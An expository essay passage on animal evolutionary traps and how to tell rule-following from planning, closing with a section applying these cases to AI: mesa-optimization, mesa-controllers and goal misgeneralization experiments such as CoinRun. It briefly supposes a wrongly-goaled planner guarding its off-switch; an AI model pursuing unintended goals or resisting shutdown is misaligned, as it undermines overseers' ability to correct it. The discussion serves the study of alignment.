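The daily survival figures overstate deaths because they also treat animals that left the area as losses. If true daily survival were 0.58, fewer than one untrained male in 200 would be alive after ten days, but the team found only five of 17 dead. The toad deaths alone are weak evidence for training, since chance could easily produce a difference of five deaths to two among about 30 males. The statistical models of survival are stronger evidence, because they fitted the data far better when they included training as well as sex. However, the drug also kills parasitic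 worms, so it could have helped trained quolls in another way.

The two trained males that died had attacked large toads. They had learned from a small dead toad, and the aversion may not have carried over to a large one that moves and makes sounds. O'Donnell and colleagues also suggested that the dose may not have made these males ill.

Later releases had mixed results. NESP Landscapes' *Teaching quolls not to eat cane toads* describes the release of 50 trained, captive-reared quolls near a ranger station in Kakadu National Park. In *Avoiding the last supper*, Cremona, Spencer and colleagues (2017) used parentage tests to identify the mothers of 12 wild-born quolls in the park. They found that trained females had reproduced and that their children and grandchildren had survived among toads. The tests can't show why, but the descendants may have learned to avoid toads from their mothers or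 from small toads, or inherited some caution.

Kakadu National Park's *Expansion of the 'Toad Smart' Quolls Project* reports that staff released 22 trained quolls and seven untrained ones in another part of the park in 2016. Three weeks later, three trained quolls were still alive at the site. Dingoes had apparently killed six of the released animals, and toads had apparently killed four. Staff released nine more trained quolls in 2017, of which two survived. Toads probably killed five of the nine, a larger share than among the untrained males in the first trial. The park stopped further releases until researchers could refine the method.

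The 2016 quolls came from Astell Island, where the government had moved 45 quolls in 2003 to protect them from toads. Although the 2016 quolls had been trained to avoid toads, feral cats and dingoes killed many of them on the mainland, and researchers then tested the island animals' fear responses, according to Science News Explores' *Uh oh! New approach to saving this species imperiled it*.

Reaching enough wild animals is also difficult. *Not such silly sausages* reports that in field trials of toad sausages, about 61% of wild quolls ate the first bait they encountered, and 40% to 68% of those developed an aversion. The first bait therefore trained only about 24% to 41% of quolls. Crocodiles provide better evidence that free-ranging animals can learn from baits. In *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024)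 put out 2,395 detoxified toad carcasses laced with a chemical that causes nausea. Freshwater crocodiles soon refused these but kept eating chicken baits, so they had learned to avoid toads rather than all baits.

Both learning and natural selection may contribute when a whole population stops eating toads. *Choose your meals carefully* reports that populations of monitor lizards become unwilling to eat toads soon after toads arrive, and remain so for at least 80 years. It attributes this mainly to taste aversion. But about 40% of lizards from toad-free areas already refused a toad leg while readily eating other food. If toads killed all the others, every surviving lizard would refuse toads without having learned to. If the refusal were inherited, it would spread through natural selection.

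### Moths from lit and dark places

*Reduced flight-to-light behaviour of moth populations exposed to long-term urban light pollution* (Altermatt and Ebert, 2016) reports a test of whether moths had evolved a weaker response to lamps. The researchers collected young spindle ermine caterpillars from brightly lit towns and dark countryside in Switzerland and France. They raised them under the same laboratory conditions (a common-garden experiment), so any difference between the adults was unlikely to come from the light they had grown up under. They then released the adults at one end of a 5.7-metre cage with a light trap at the other, and counted the catch after eight hours.

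Scientific American's *Moths in Cities Don't Flock to Bright Lights* reports that nearly all the country moths in an experiment flew to the lamp, but only about two thirds of the city moths did. A later study using moths from the same experiment puts the reduction in city moths' flight to light at 30%. The article gives the sample as 1,048 moths, 320 from the country and 728 from cities, but this breakdown is doubtful because the later study measured 329 country moths. The number of populations matters more than the number of moths, because relatives and neighbours tend to be alike. The original abstract counts ten populations, while the later study counts five urban and six rural ones.

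*Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths* (Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues, 2024) later measured 680 of the stored moths. City males had forewings 3.9% smaller in area than country males, and city females had forewings 2% narrower than country females. Females with smaller wings were less likely to have flown to the light, and males showed the same tendency, but more weakly. City moths may therefore be less mobile in general, rather than specifically less responsive to lamps.

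The cage experiment can't separate these explanations, because a moth that stays where it is will never reach the trap. The lamp may have kept some moths still. Briolat and colleagues found that white LEDs at a brightness typical of the ground under a street lamp reduced moths' activity by 85% on average. If city moths are more sensitive to this effect, they avoid the trap but lose time they need for feeding and mating. Comparing how much both groups fly with the lamp off would show whether city moths are less active in general.

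Flying less could harm moths even if it saves them from lamps. Altermatt and Ebert expected it to make foraging and colonizing new places harder, and Scientific American suggested that city moths might also meet fewer mates. The experiment didn't measure these effects, so it doesn't show whether city moths with a weak response to light leave more offspring overall.

The evidence for inherited change is also incomplete. Conditions in the caterpillars' first days, or effects passed on by their mothers, could have influenced the adults. Van de Schoot and colleagues recommend raising two generations under the same conditions to separate these effects from genetic ones. Their study used the same moths, so it was not a replication.

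Results for other species are mixed. Tüzün, De Meester and Hölker (2025), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night*, found little evidence of genetic adaptation to night lighting, which they attributed partly to a shortage of suitable experiments. In one spider species, city spiders avoided light less than country spiders, which could help them catch prey near lamps. Light still affected city and country stocks of spotted wing fruit flies differently after four generations in the laboratory. But tests of ground crickets and Asian tiger mosquitoes found no evolved differences in their responses to light. *Dim light pollution prevents diapause induction in urban and rural moths* likewise reported no urban adaptation in a moth whose seasonal dormancy is disrupted by dim light. None of these studies repeated the ermine moth experiment, so they neither confirm nor refute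 its result.

### When adaptation builds the trap

Edith's checkerspot butterflies at Schneider's Meadow, near Carson City, Nevada, originally laid their eggs on *Collinsia*, a short-lived native plant. Ranchers then introduced a European plantain along with their cattle. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource*, report that caterpillars survived better on the plantain from the start, though they developed more slowly. Females that laid more eggs on *Collinsia* had also lost more of their young, a trade-off that the longer-lived plantain removed.

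Selection favoured females that chose the plantain. According to *Mosaics of climatic stress across species' ranges*, 5% of the butterflies preferred it in 1982 and all of them did by 2005. As a rough estimate of the strength of selection, a reproductive advantage of about 39% per generation would raise the share from 5% to 99% in 23 generations, assuming one generation a year and preferences passed on unchanged.

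The owners removed their cattle in 2005. Grass grew up around the plantain and shaded the caterpillars, which need warmth. The population died out. *Collinsia* still grew in drier places that the grass had not affected, but none of the butterflies used it any more. Researchers saw no butterflies in the meadow from 2008 to 2012, even though the grass soon thinned and the habitat became suitable again. In 2013 and 2014, butterflies that fed only on *Collinsia* recolonized the meadow from elsewhere.

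While the cattle were there, the plantain was not a trap by Robertson and Hutto's criteria, because the butterflies preferred the plant on which they did better. The danger came from losing the variation in preference. Each generation's success depended on current conditions, so selection did not preserve the use of *Collinsia* for a future without cattle. UT Jackson School of Geosciences' *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction* quotes Singer as saying that in 1993 he and his colleagues predicted the extinction, because people could change the land faster than the butterflies could evolve.

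Taylor's checkerspot, an endangered butterfly of the Pacific Northwest, may face a similar problem. Severns and Guzman-Martinez report in *Plant Pathogen Invasion Modifies the Eco-Evolutionary Host Plant Interactions* (2021) that it has come to depend on the same plantain. A plant disease from Europe now kills the plantain's leaves in winter, when the caterpillars are feeding. The only native food plant available then is rare where the butterflies live.

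### When correction comes before extinction

Selection can rescue a population only if enough animals with a safer inherited response survive to rebuild it. Suppose that a trap halves the number of susceptible animals each generation, while animals that avoid it increase by 20% and pass the avoidance on to all their young. If 1% of 10,000 animals avoid the trap at first, the population after *t* generations is

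*N* = 9,900 × 0.5^*t* + 100 × 1.2^*t*.

The population falls to about 440 in the seventh generation and then recovers. If no animals avoided the trap, fewer than one would be left by the fourteenth generation.

The starting number matters as well as the percentage. In a population of 200, the same 1% is only two animals, and the population would fall to about nine, which chance could easily eliminate. If the number of surviving offspring per animal follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2, each of the two animals' lines of descendants has about a 69% chance of eventually dying out, and there is about a 47% chance that both will. With 100 such animals at the start, the chance of losing every line is negligible.

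A population can escape a trap by evolving either to avoid it or to survive it. *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance* considers both possibilities in wasps that lay their eggs in other insects. The wasps could evolve to avoid an unsuitable invasive host, or their young could evolve physical changes that let them survive in it.

Learning can give selection more time by slowing the population's decline. If training kept 90% of the susceptible animals in each generation instead of 50%, the population would shrink much more gradually. But the advantage of inherited avoidance would fall from 2.4 times (1.2/0.5) to about 1.3 times (1.2/0.9), so it would spread more slowly and the population could come to depend on training.

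Quolls in the Artesian Range in north-western Australia may be at an early stage of this process. The Australian Wildlife Conservancy found that their numbers fell by 73% after toads arrived, but it still found quolls at most of the sites two years later. It hopes the surviving population will become more averse to toads, perhaps through inheritance. Some Queensland quolls have lived alongside toads for decades, and the Conservancy suggests they may have learned from eating small ones.

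The time available for natural selection has to be measured in generations. A century of electric lighting covers about 100 generations of a moth that breeds every year, but only three or four of a turtle that takes 30 years to mature. Inheriting a weaker response to brightness might help turtle hatchlings on lit beaches but make it harder for them to find the sea on dark ones.

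## How to tell a fixed rule from a plan, and what the animal is pursuing

An animal caught in a trap may be following a rule or acting on a plan based on a false belief. A male jewel beetle that stays on a beer bottle could be applying a rule such as "hold on to anything brown, shiny and bumpy". It could also be trying to father young and have mistaken the bottle for a female. The second explanation is far-fetched for a beetle, but watching the beetle does not rule it out. People who plan also make this kind of mistake, as when a driver with an old map sets out for a bridge that no longer exists.

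A planner chooses the action *a* that gives the largest value of

Σ *P*(*o* | *a*)·*U*(*o*),

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is how likely the planner thinks outcome *o* is if it does *a*, *U*(*o*) is how much it values that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes it considers. A fixed rule involves no such comparison. With false enough beliefs, a planner will do exactly what the rule-follower does. To separate them, an experimenter can change one belief or one value and check whether the animal's behaviour changes as the sum requires.

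| Test | Expected from a fixed rule | Expected from a planner | What can blur the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the target midway | The movement continues | The movement stops | Planners also commit to short movements |
| Make the outcome worthless | No change until the animal meets the outcome again | An immediate change | A full stomach can weaken a rule too |
| Block the usual route | The animal tries it anyway | The animal takes a route that gets through | A simple rule may happen to pick the right route |
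| Show that the action fails | The animal repeats it | The animal switches | Fatigue or learning can also end the repetition |

The test of value needs the most care. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar water. In a different cage, the experimenter lets it drink sugar water and then makes it ill. The rat then returns to the lever, but pressing no longer delivers sugar water. If it predicts what pressing will bring, it should press less from the start. If it presses only because pressing was rewarded in the past, it should carry on until it tastes sugar water again. The quolls that refused toads after a nauseating bait did not face this test, because their illness changed how they responded to the toad itself and they did not have to work out that some other action would lead to one.

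### The goose and the missing egg

*Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), by Lorenz and Tinbergen, is the classic source for the first test. A goose that sees an egg outside her nest stretches her neck over it and pulls it back with the underside of her bill, moving the bill from side to side to keep the egg on course. If someone takes the egg away partway through, she keeps pulling her head back to the nest.

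The result suited Lorenz's view of instinct. Brigandt (2004) explains in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz* that Lorenz drew a sharp line between instinctive behaviour and behaviour based on experience, and denied that either could shade into the other during an animal's life or over evolution. But the result shows only that the goose does not need the egg to finish the movement, and is little evidence of how she came to start it. A golfer who has planned a shot for a minute will also complete the swing if someone snatches the ball away at the last moment.

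The result also doesn't prove that the movement is a preset sequence. In *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration, a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a target until the program cuts the link between the mouse and the cursor. The person keeps making the movements that would have held the cursor in place, and so does a simple feedback model. Cutting the link represents the loss of the egg's pressure on the goose's bill.

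Measuring the speed of the goose's bill could help to distinguish a preset movement from one controlled by feedback. Suppose that, under feedback, she pulls at a speed proportional to the difference between a target pressure and the pressure she feels. If the target is 10 and the egg gives 8, the difference is 2. When the egg disappears, the difference rises to 10, so she should pull five times as fast, up to the limit of her muscles. A preset movement would continue at the same speed. Neither mechanism involves planning, though, so a test for planning would need more than a single pull. An experimenter could remove the egg at the same point on many trials and see whether the goose stops reaching for it.

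### The wasp that was said to repeat herself forever

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes in alone, comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the well-known version of the story, an observer did this forty times and the wasp never changed her routine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for about thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

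Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the forty repetitions to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported them in 1879. Fabre also tested another colony of the same species. After he had moved the cricket two or three times, one wasp there seized it by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours did the same sooner or later. At a third site, the wasp he tested repeated the routine every time. Fabre treated the flexible wasps as exceptions.

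A popular biology book of 1931 retold Fabre's story and, in the same paragraph, described an American wasp that had stopped repeating herself. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who listed that book among his references, left out the American wasp when he told the story in 1963. Dennett and Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge. Keijzer found several later tests, none of which supports endless repetition as the rule:

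| Observers | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham | One *Sphex ichneumonea* | Took the prey straight in after 4, 4 and 7 repetitions on different days |
| Gerard Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions before the wasp changed her routine |
| Walter Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than 3 or 4 repetitions |
| Jane Brockmann | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 took the prey straight in, 5 gave up looking for it and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

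The visit may also have a purpose. Teschner pointed out that some wasps turn round inside the burrow so they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought repeating the visit was almost certainly useful because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards.

Even a planner would then repeat the visit for a while. Suppose it starts with no idea how often prey gets moved. After *n* moves in a row, a standard estimate of the chance of another is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the planner treats that estimate as the true chance, it should expect to need another *n* + 2 visits before the prey stays put. If the risk of jamming from skipping the visit is as bad as ten extra visits, the planner should change its routine once *n* is above 8. Four or seven repetitions are therefore no evidence against planning, but forty would be hard to explain as planning unless jamming is very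 harmful.

Stopping is not evidence for planning either. Each repetition might weaken the urge to go inside until the animal moves on to the next step in the sequence. Animals can also learn, without predicting anything, that an action no longer brings a reward. Mesich (2022) trained fire-bellied toads to strike at a cricket on a screen by rewarding every fifth attempt, then withheld the reward, the usual way of weakening a learned response. The study tested whether the old surroundings or a fresh reward would bring the striking back.

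One of Teschner's wasps gives better evidence of flexibility. Her burrow was on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid out of reach six times as she turned round. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and held it back with her legs while she turned. This is only one wasp, and she may have found the solution by trial and error.

Baerends also found flexibility that is missing from the cricket story. *Ammophila* wasps look after several nests at once. He changed the contents of artificial plaster nests and showed that a wasp checks her larva and its food on one visit, then adjusts how many caterpillars she brings, even the next day. This requires memory but could still be search-free control, because each inspection could set an internal state that determines how much food she brings later.

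Keijzer concludes that the evidence has been mixed from the beginning and suggests that the story may act on people like a supernormal stimulus.

### Blocked routes and hidden prey

Toads get around obstacles well enough to look as if they plan. Collett (1982), in *Do Toads Plan Routes?*, put a fence of thin rods between green toads and a container of mealworms. The toads walked round the end of the fence, and screens hid the worms once they had set off. When the toads stopped, they turned to face roughly where the worms were. The direction they faced differed clearly between worms 10 and 22 centimetres behind the fence, so they must have registered the distance before they left.

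When Collett made a gap in the fence, toads aimed for it in 90% of trials. He then put an unbroken second fence behind the first. Toads still headed for the gap in about half the trials, though it now led only to another fence. When he joined the ends of the two fences, making the gap the only way in or out of the space between them, the toads went for it just as often.

The toads had noticed the rear fence, because when the front fence had two gaps, they preferred the one in line with a gap in the rear fence. But they did the same when the worms were *between* the fences, where a gap in the rear fence was no use to them. In that test, 68% of approaches were toward the gap with another behind it, 9% toward the other gap and 23% straight at the prey. Collett concluded that features such as a gap's width and its closeness to the prey and to the toad's midline add to its attraction, and that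 the toad heads for the most attractive gap. The toad chooses among the options in front of it without comparing their results.

*Portia* jumping spiders, which hunt other spiders, are better at avoiding routes that don't lead to prey. Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, tested 15 species of *Portia* and related spiders. Each spider began on top of a tower, from which it could see prey. The tower was surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid, so the spider had to take one of two roundabout walkways, only one of which led to the prey. The spider could no longer see the prey once it climbed down, and it sometimes had to pass the wrong walkway to reach the correct one. All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

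In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson (2019) gave *Portia africana* a detour that was always available and a direct causeway that was only sometimes there. After seeing prey, the spiders usually took the causeway if it was there and the detour if it was not. After seeing pieces of leaf instead, they never took the detour, so the spiders that took it after seeing prey were not simply exploring.

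Cross and Jackson interpret the 2016 results as genuine cognition based on representation. The spiders must have kept some information about what they saw from the tower. But Collett's toads also kept information about hidden prey and still walked into the cage, so representation alone does not show planning. A spider might succeed with a rule such as "look along the path from the prey back toward yourself, and go to where it begins", and jumping spiders do scan their surroundings before a detour. Arguably, though, tracing a path by eye to see whether it connects is already a simple search. The dispute is partly about whether planning has to happen in the head or can use the scene in view.

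The leaf trials are not a full test of value, because a leaf may never have prompted the spider to hunt. In a better test, researchers would show a spider a different kind of prey at the end of each walkway, feed it one kind until it lost interest in that kind, and see which way it went. In another, they would offer it two routes of different lengths to the prey. *Risk assessment and the use of novel shortcuts in spatial detouring tasks* argues that selection should favour spiders that can judge such differences. The detour experiments are good evidence that *Portia* remembers which path leads to its prey, but they do not establish that it compares imagined journeys.

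### What makes a toad snap

Even after we show that an animal follows a rule, we still have to find out what it is pursuing. The German neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert has studied this in common toads since the 1960s. *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes how he moved black shapes around a toad against a white background and counted how often it turned toward them. Within limits, lengthening a bar in its direction of movement made it more "worm-like" to the toads. They did not treat the same bar as prey when it moved at right angles to its length. Toads make this distinction as soon as they have changed from tadpoles, before they have caught anything.

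Toads snap at the front end of a black bar moving across a white background, where a real worm's head would be. With a white bar on a black background, they snap at the back end and usually miss. In both cases, they aim at the edge where the bar's movement turns light to dark.

Ewert also recorded from cells in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives input from the eyes, in freely moving toads. When a bar moved lengthwise, certain cells fired strongly just before the toad turned toward it. When the bar moved crosswise, these cells fired only once or twice and the toad stayed still. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells made toads turn or snap when no prey was there. After damage to a neighbouring region that normally inhibits the cells, toads treated any moving object as prey.

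These experiments test the cells' role in several ways, so they provide stronger evidence than a correlation would. They do not show that one type of cell produces a response alone. Electrical stimulation affects a patch of tissue, and Ewert thinks each response depends on a combination of cell types.

### Food, or a small moving thing?

Philosophers have argued for decades over what such a cell's activity represents. A toad or frog that snaps at a rolling pellet has made a mistake if the activity means "food", but has perceived the pellet correctly and just gets no meal if it means "small moving thing". The main theories in this debate are teleological. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they hold that what a mental state represents depends at least partly on functions, and most of their proponents understand a function as what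 something was selected for.

Fred Dretske started from the idea that some things indicate others, as tree rings indicate a tree's age. He held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In a toad's natural surroundings, the cells' firing indicates both food and small moving things, and selection could have favoured it for either. Dretske accepted in 1986 that nothing settles what such a state represents in an animal with a single fixed way of detecting something. His solution relied on learning, because an animal that can learn to recognise food by many cues has a state that tracks food rather than any one cue.

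Toads can learn to some extent. After a person had fed them by hand, Ewert's toads began to treat large moving objects, such as the hand, as prey. The strongest objection to Dretske's solution is that the cues an animal responds to at any moment still form a definite list, so the firing might mean "worm-like or hand-like thing" instead of "food". Dretske replied that learning can always add to the list, but it is hard to see why cues that a toad has not yet learned should determine what its brain represents now.

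In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a signal means depends on the part of the system that uses it, which she calls the consumer. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that run up into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. The first alarm means "leopard" because running up into a tree is the appropriate response to a leopard. In the toad, the consumer is whatever turns the signal into a snap. Snapping helped the toad's ancestors survive when it brought them food, so the signal means "food" and snapping at a pellet is an error.

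Paul Pietroski objected to consumer theories in 1992 with a story about imaginary animals called kimus. A mutation makes some kimus enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill each morning to watch the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the trait spreads. On a consumer theory, what the kimus see on the hill seems to mean "no predators there", even though they have never noticed a predator and would not recognise one. Millikan's defenders can accept this result, since they do not require an animal to be able to detect what its states represent. To critics, the result seems to explain why the kimus survived rather than what they perceive.

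Karen Neander argued that the function of a sensory cell is to respond to particular features. The toad's cells were selected for firing at worm-like movement, and feeding the toad is a further effect, so the cells represent a worm-like moving thing. In support, she noted that neuroethologists explain the toad's behaviour in terms of worm-like stimuli rather than prey.

*No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026) objects that this support is circular. The scientific explanation establishes what makes the cells fire. To infer what they represent, Neander has to add a premise from her own theory, that a state can represent only what it is causally sensitive to. Scientists' wording doesn't settle the question either, since studies of one type of cell in moths' ears variously describe it as concerned with bat calls, the risk of predation and ultrasound. The objection removes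 a piece of evidence for Neander's theory, but the theory could still be right.

Applied to Ewert's experiments, the two readings differ in only one of these cases:

| Case | If the signal means "food" | If it means "worm-like moving thing" |
|---|---|---|
| A crawling earthworm | Correct | Correct |
| A black bar moving lengthwise | Mistaken | Correct |
| A crosswise bar, after brain damage | Mistaken | Mistaken |
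| Electrical stimulation with nothing there | Mistaken | Mistaken |

### Why normal behaviour cannot decide

In a meadow where everything worm-like is food, a toad would make the same snaps whether its rule was "snap at food" or "snap at worm-like things", so watching a thousand snaps would not favour either rule. Even if ten of them were at something inedible, they would reveal little, because a toad that wanted only food but recognised it by its movement would snap at those things too. An informative case is one where the two rules predict different behaviour and the animal has a chance to tell food from inedible worm-like things. Switching lamps provided a similar test of the compass and reflex explanations of why insects circle.

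Such cases suggest that worm-like movement controls a toad's snap, while food can change what the toad snaps at later. A moving cardboard bar is enough to trigger the snap, but the same bar turned crosswise is not. Hand-feeding broadened the range of objects that toads snapped at, and when Ewert's group inactivated a region of the forebrain involved in learning, the original preference returned. Toads also stop responding to a worm-like dummy that they see repeatedly, yet may respond fully to a differently marked one of the same size. The proxy that a toad pursues can therefore shift with experience, even though the toad snaps without checking whether the object is edible.

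Knowing the mechanism lets us predict what an animal will do in untested conditions. To predict that toads will miss a white bar on a black background, for example, we need to know that they aim at a darkening edge, not just that they catch worms. Mechanisms can also help show whether an animal plans. If recordings from *Portia* showed activity that ran through each route in turn before the spider set off, and that changed when an experimenter blocked one of the routes, the case for search would be much stronger.

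But no recording from the toad's brain will settle the argument between Dretske, Millikan and Neander, because they could agree about what every cell does and still disagree about what makes a state represent anything. Neander's description is more useful for predicting which objects a toad will snap at, and Millikan's for explaining why toads have the response at all. Some philosophers conclude that what a state represents depends on what the researcher wants to explain, and that there is no further fact to find. *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* argues that there are strong reasons to resist this view, including that psychologists routinely explain perception in terms of whether it is accurate.

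## What the animal cases can and cannot show about trained AI systems

When an AI system does well in training, its behaviour fits more than one rule, as does the behaviour of a toad that has met only real worms. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which developers adjust until the program's outputs score well. A good score shows that the behaviour works in training, but not which rule produces it or how the system will behave elsewhere.

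Like training, natural selection acts on results, and favours any rule that leaves more offspring. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) drew this comparison and illustrated the problem with an imaginary maze. Training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door happens to be red, so "go to doors" and "go to red things" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might follow either rule. A sea turtle hatchling faces a similar change when someone builds a lit street behind a beach where the sea had always been the brightest direction.

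### Learned search

Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with optimizers, which they define as systems that search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer. Its internal objective only has to give good results in training, so it can differ from the objective its developers used to train it.

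"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses evolution to illustrate mesa-optimizers, which are optimizers produced by another optimization process. Plants follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance, while humans also search for ways to reach goals of their own, and may decide not to have children. Humans are mesa-optimizers by this definition, but nothing suggests that mayflies or hatchlings are. Animal traps therefore show how much can go wrong without a mesa-optimizer. They are a poorer guide to a language model that writes out several plans and picks one, since that model is visibly searching.

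Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of when training would favour search. Suppose a system has to deal with *N* kinds of situation, each needing a different policy. Training can supply *P* bits of selection, where one bit halves the number of candidate policies. It spends *f*(*x*) bits on building a search that contributes *x* bits in any situation, and divides the rest among ready-made rules for the *N* situations. Each situation then gets a total of

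(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

As an example with invented values, let *P* be 1,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*². The best value of *x* is then *N*/2. With 10 situations, search contributes 5 bits and rules 97.5, for a total of 102.5, which is barely better than the 100 bits that rules would supply alone. With 50 situations, search contributes 25 bits and rules 7.5, for a total of 32.5, compared with 20 from rules alone. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions, but it suggests why a hatchling could do without search. A hatchling makes one crawl, and natural beaches were alike in the ways that mattered for finding the sea.

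### Steering without search

In 2020, the alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguished learned systems that search from those that only steer, as a thermostat does. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski uses "mesa-controller" for any learned system that steers effectively toward an objective. The term includes mesa-optimizers but is most useful for systems that pursue an outcome without search.

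Demski argues that a searcher and a controller are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because the consequences are the same. The boundary between them is also unclear. Demski's scale runs from a program that tries every possible strategy to a table that lists a response to every input. Methods that try only promising options fall in between, as do methods such as calculus that compute an answer without trying any. *Portia* spiders, which may trace a path by eye before setting off, would be just as hard to place.

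Controllers may be less worrying than planners because a network seems unlikely to memorize effective strategies for an objective it was never trained on. A planner with the wrong goal can work out what to do in a new situation, but memorized responses would serve that goal only if they were all wrong in the same direction. Demski answers that realistic controllers compress many responses into a simpler strategy rather than storing each one separately, and that strategy can generalize in the wrong direction. The behavior of sea turtle hatchlings supports this answer. They follow one rule about brightness at every step, so on a lit beach they crawl a long way toward the road.

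But Demski's argument applies only if the controller is as effective as the searcher, and trapped animals are less effective than planners would be. A sea turtle hatchling that crawls toward a lamp does nothing to keep it lit, and anyone can end the mistake by switching the lamp off. A planner with the same goal might guard the switch. Traps are evidence that an animal can pursue a harmful target without search, but not that controllers are as dangerous as planners.

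Richard Ngo objected that "mesa-controller" covers any highly competent policy, and suggested saying "competent policy" instead. Demski proposed excluding systems that are "totally myopic", such as one that answers each question without steering the world in any direction, but did not settle on a definition of the phrase. A hatchling shows the difficulty, because it responds only to the light it sees at each moment yet travels steadily in one direction.

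### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated a competent mistake of this kind in CoinRun, an arcade-style video game. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent started at the left of each level, had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and was rewarded only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

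The reward had been correct throughout, but it could not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". The agent's run to the end also didn't show whether it was moving right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this separately and found that moving right was the better explanation.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who only counted coins might therefore think the agent had partly learned the right goal, just as someone who counted moths at a lamp might think the lamp draws them from far away.

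The agents in the original CoinRun experiment were feedforward networks, in which information passes once from input to output. Such a network might perform a short search within its layers, but running to the right doesn't require one. The agents are therefore more like hatchlings on a lit beach than people who decide not to have children.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues resembles Tinbergen's work with dummies. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, so it was following colour more than shape. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests,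 agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin experiment to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what the developers want. Both can happen in the same system. Evolution offers a parallel only for misgeneralization, because it has no designer whose intentions the objective could fail to capture. The cases of animals drawn to lamps and bottles therefore can't show what happens when developers reward the wrong thing.

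### Which animals stay competent

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system remains competent. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent kept following. It moved skilfully around obstacles while its score fell further below zero, though it could observe the penalties. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the first failure was goal misgeneralization, because the agent with the inverted view could no longer do anything coherent.

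Such failures also occur outside games and reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of sums with two unknown values, in which it had to ask the user for each value. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before answering. It could still do arithmetic, but it behaved as though it had to ask at least one question.

Their definition does not require an internal representation of a goal or a desire to pursue it, so it can be applied to animals without settling what a toad's brain cells represent. The main cases sort as follows:

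| Case | Does competence survive? | Is there harm? | Goal misgeneralization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayfly laying on asphalt | Yes | Her eggs die | Close match |
| Hatchling crawling straight to a lamp | Yes | Many die | Close match |
| Quoll attacking a large toad | Yes | It usually dies | Close match |
| Male jewel beetle on a bottle | Yes | Likely, but nobody has measured it | Probable match |
| Hatchling crawling with no steady direction | No | Many die | No, it has lost its way |
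| Insect turning over above a light | No | It crashes | No, it has lost control of flight |
| Gull chick pecking at a rod | Yes | None shown | No, there is no shown failure |

Shah and colleagues also require that the system could still achieve the intended goal in the new conditions. Their provisional test is whether a little extra training would be enough. Quolls come closest to passing this test, because a single nauseating meal can put some of them off toads, and they don't have to relearn how to hunt. Researchers cannot retrain a hatchling during its crawl, so the evidence for hatchlings is less direct. At Barrow Island, hatchlings headed seaward more reliably when a dune stood in front of the lamp, which suggests that they could still find the sea.

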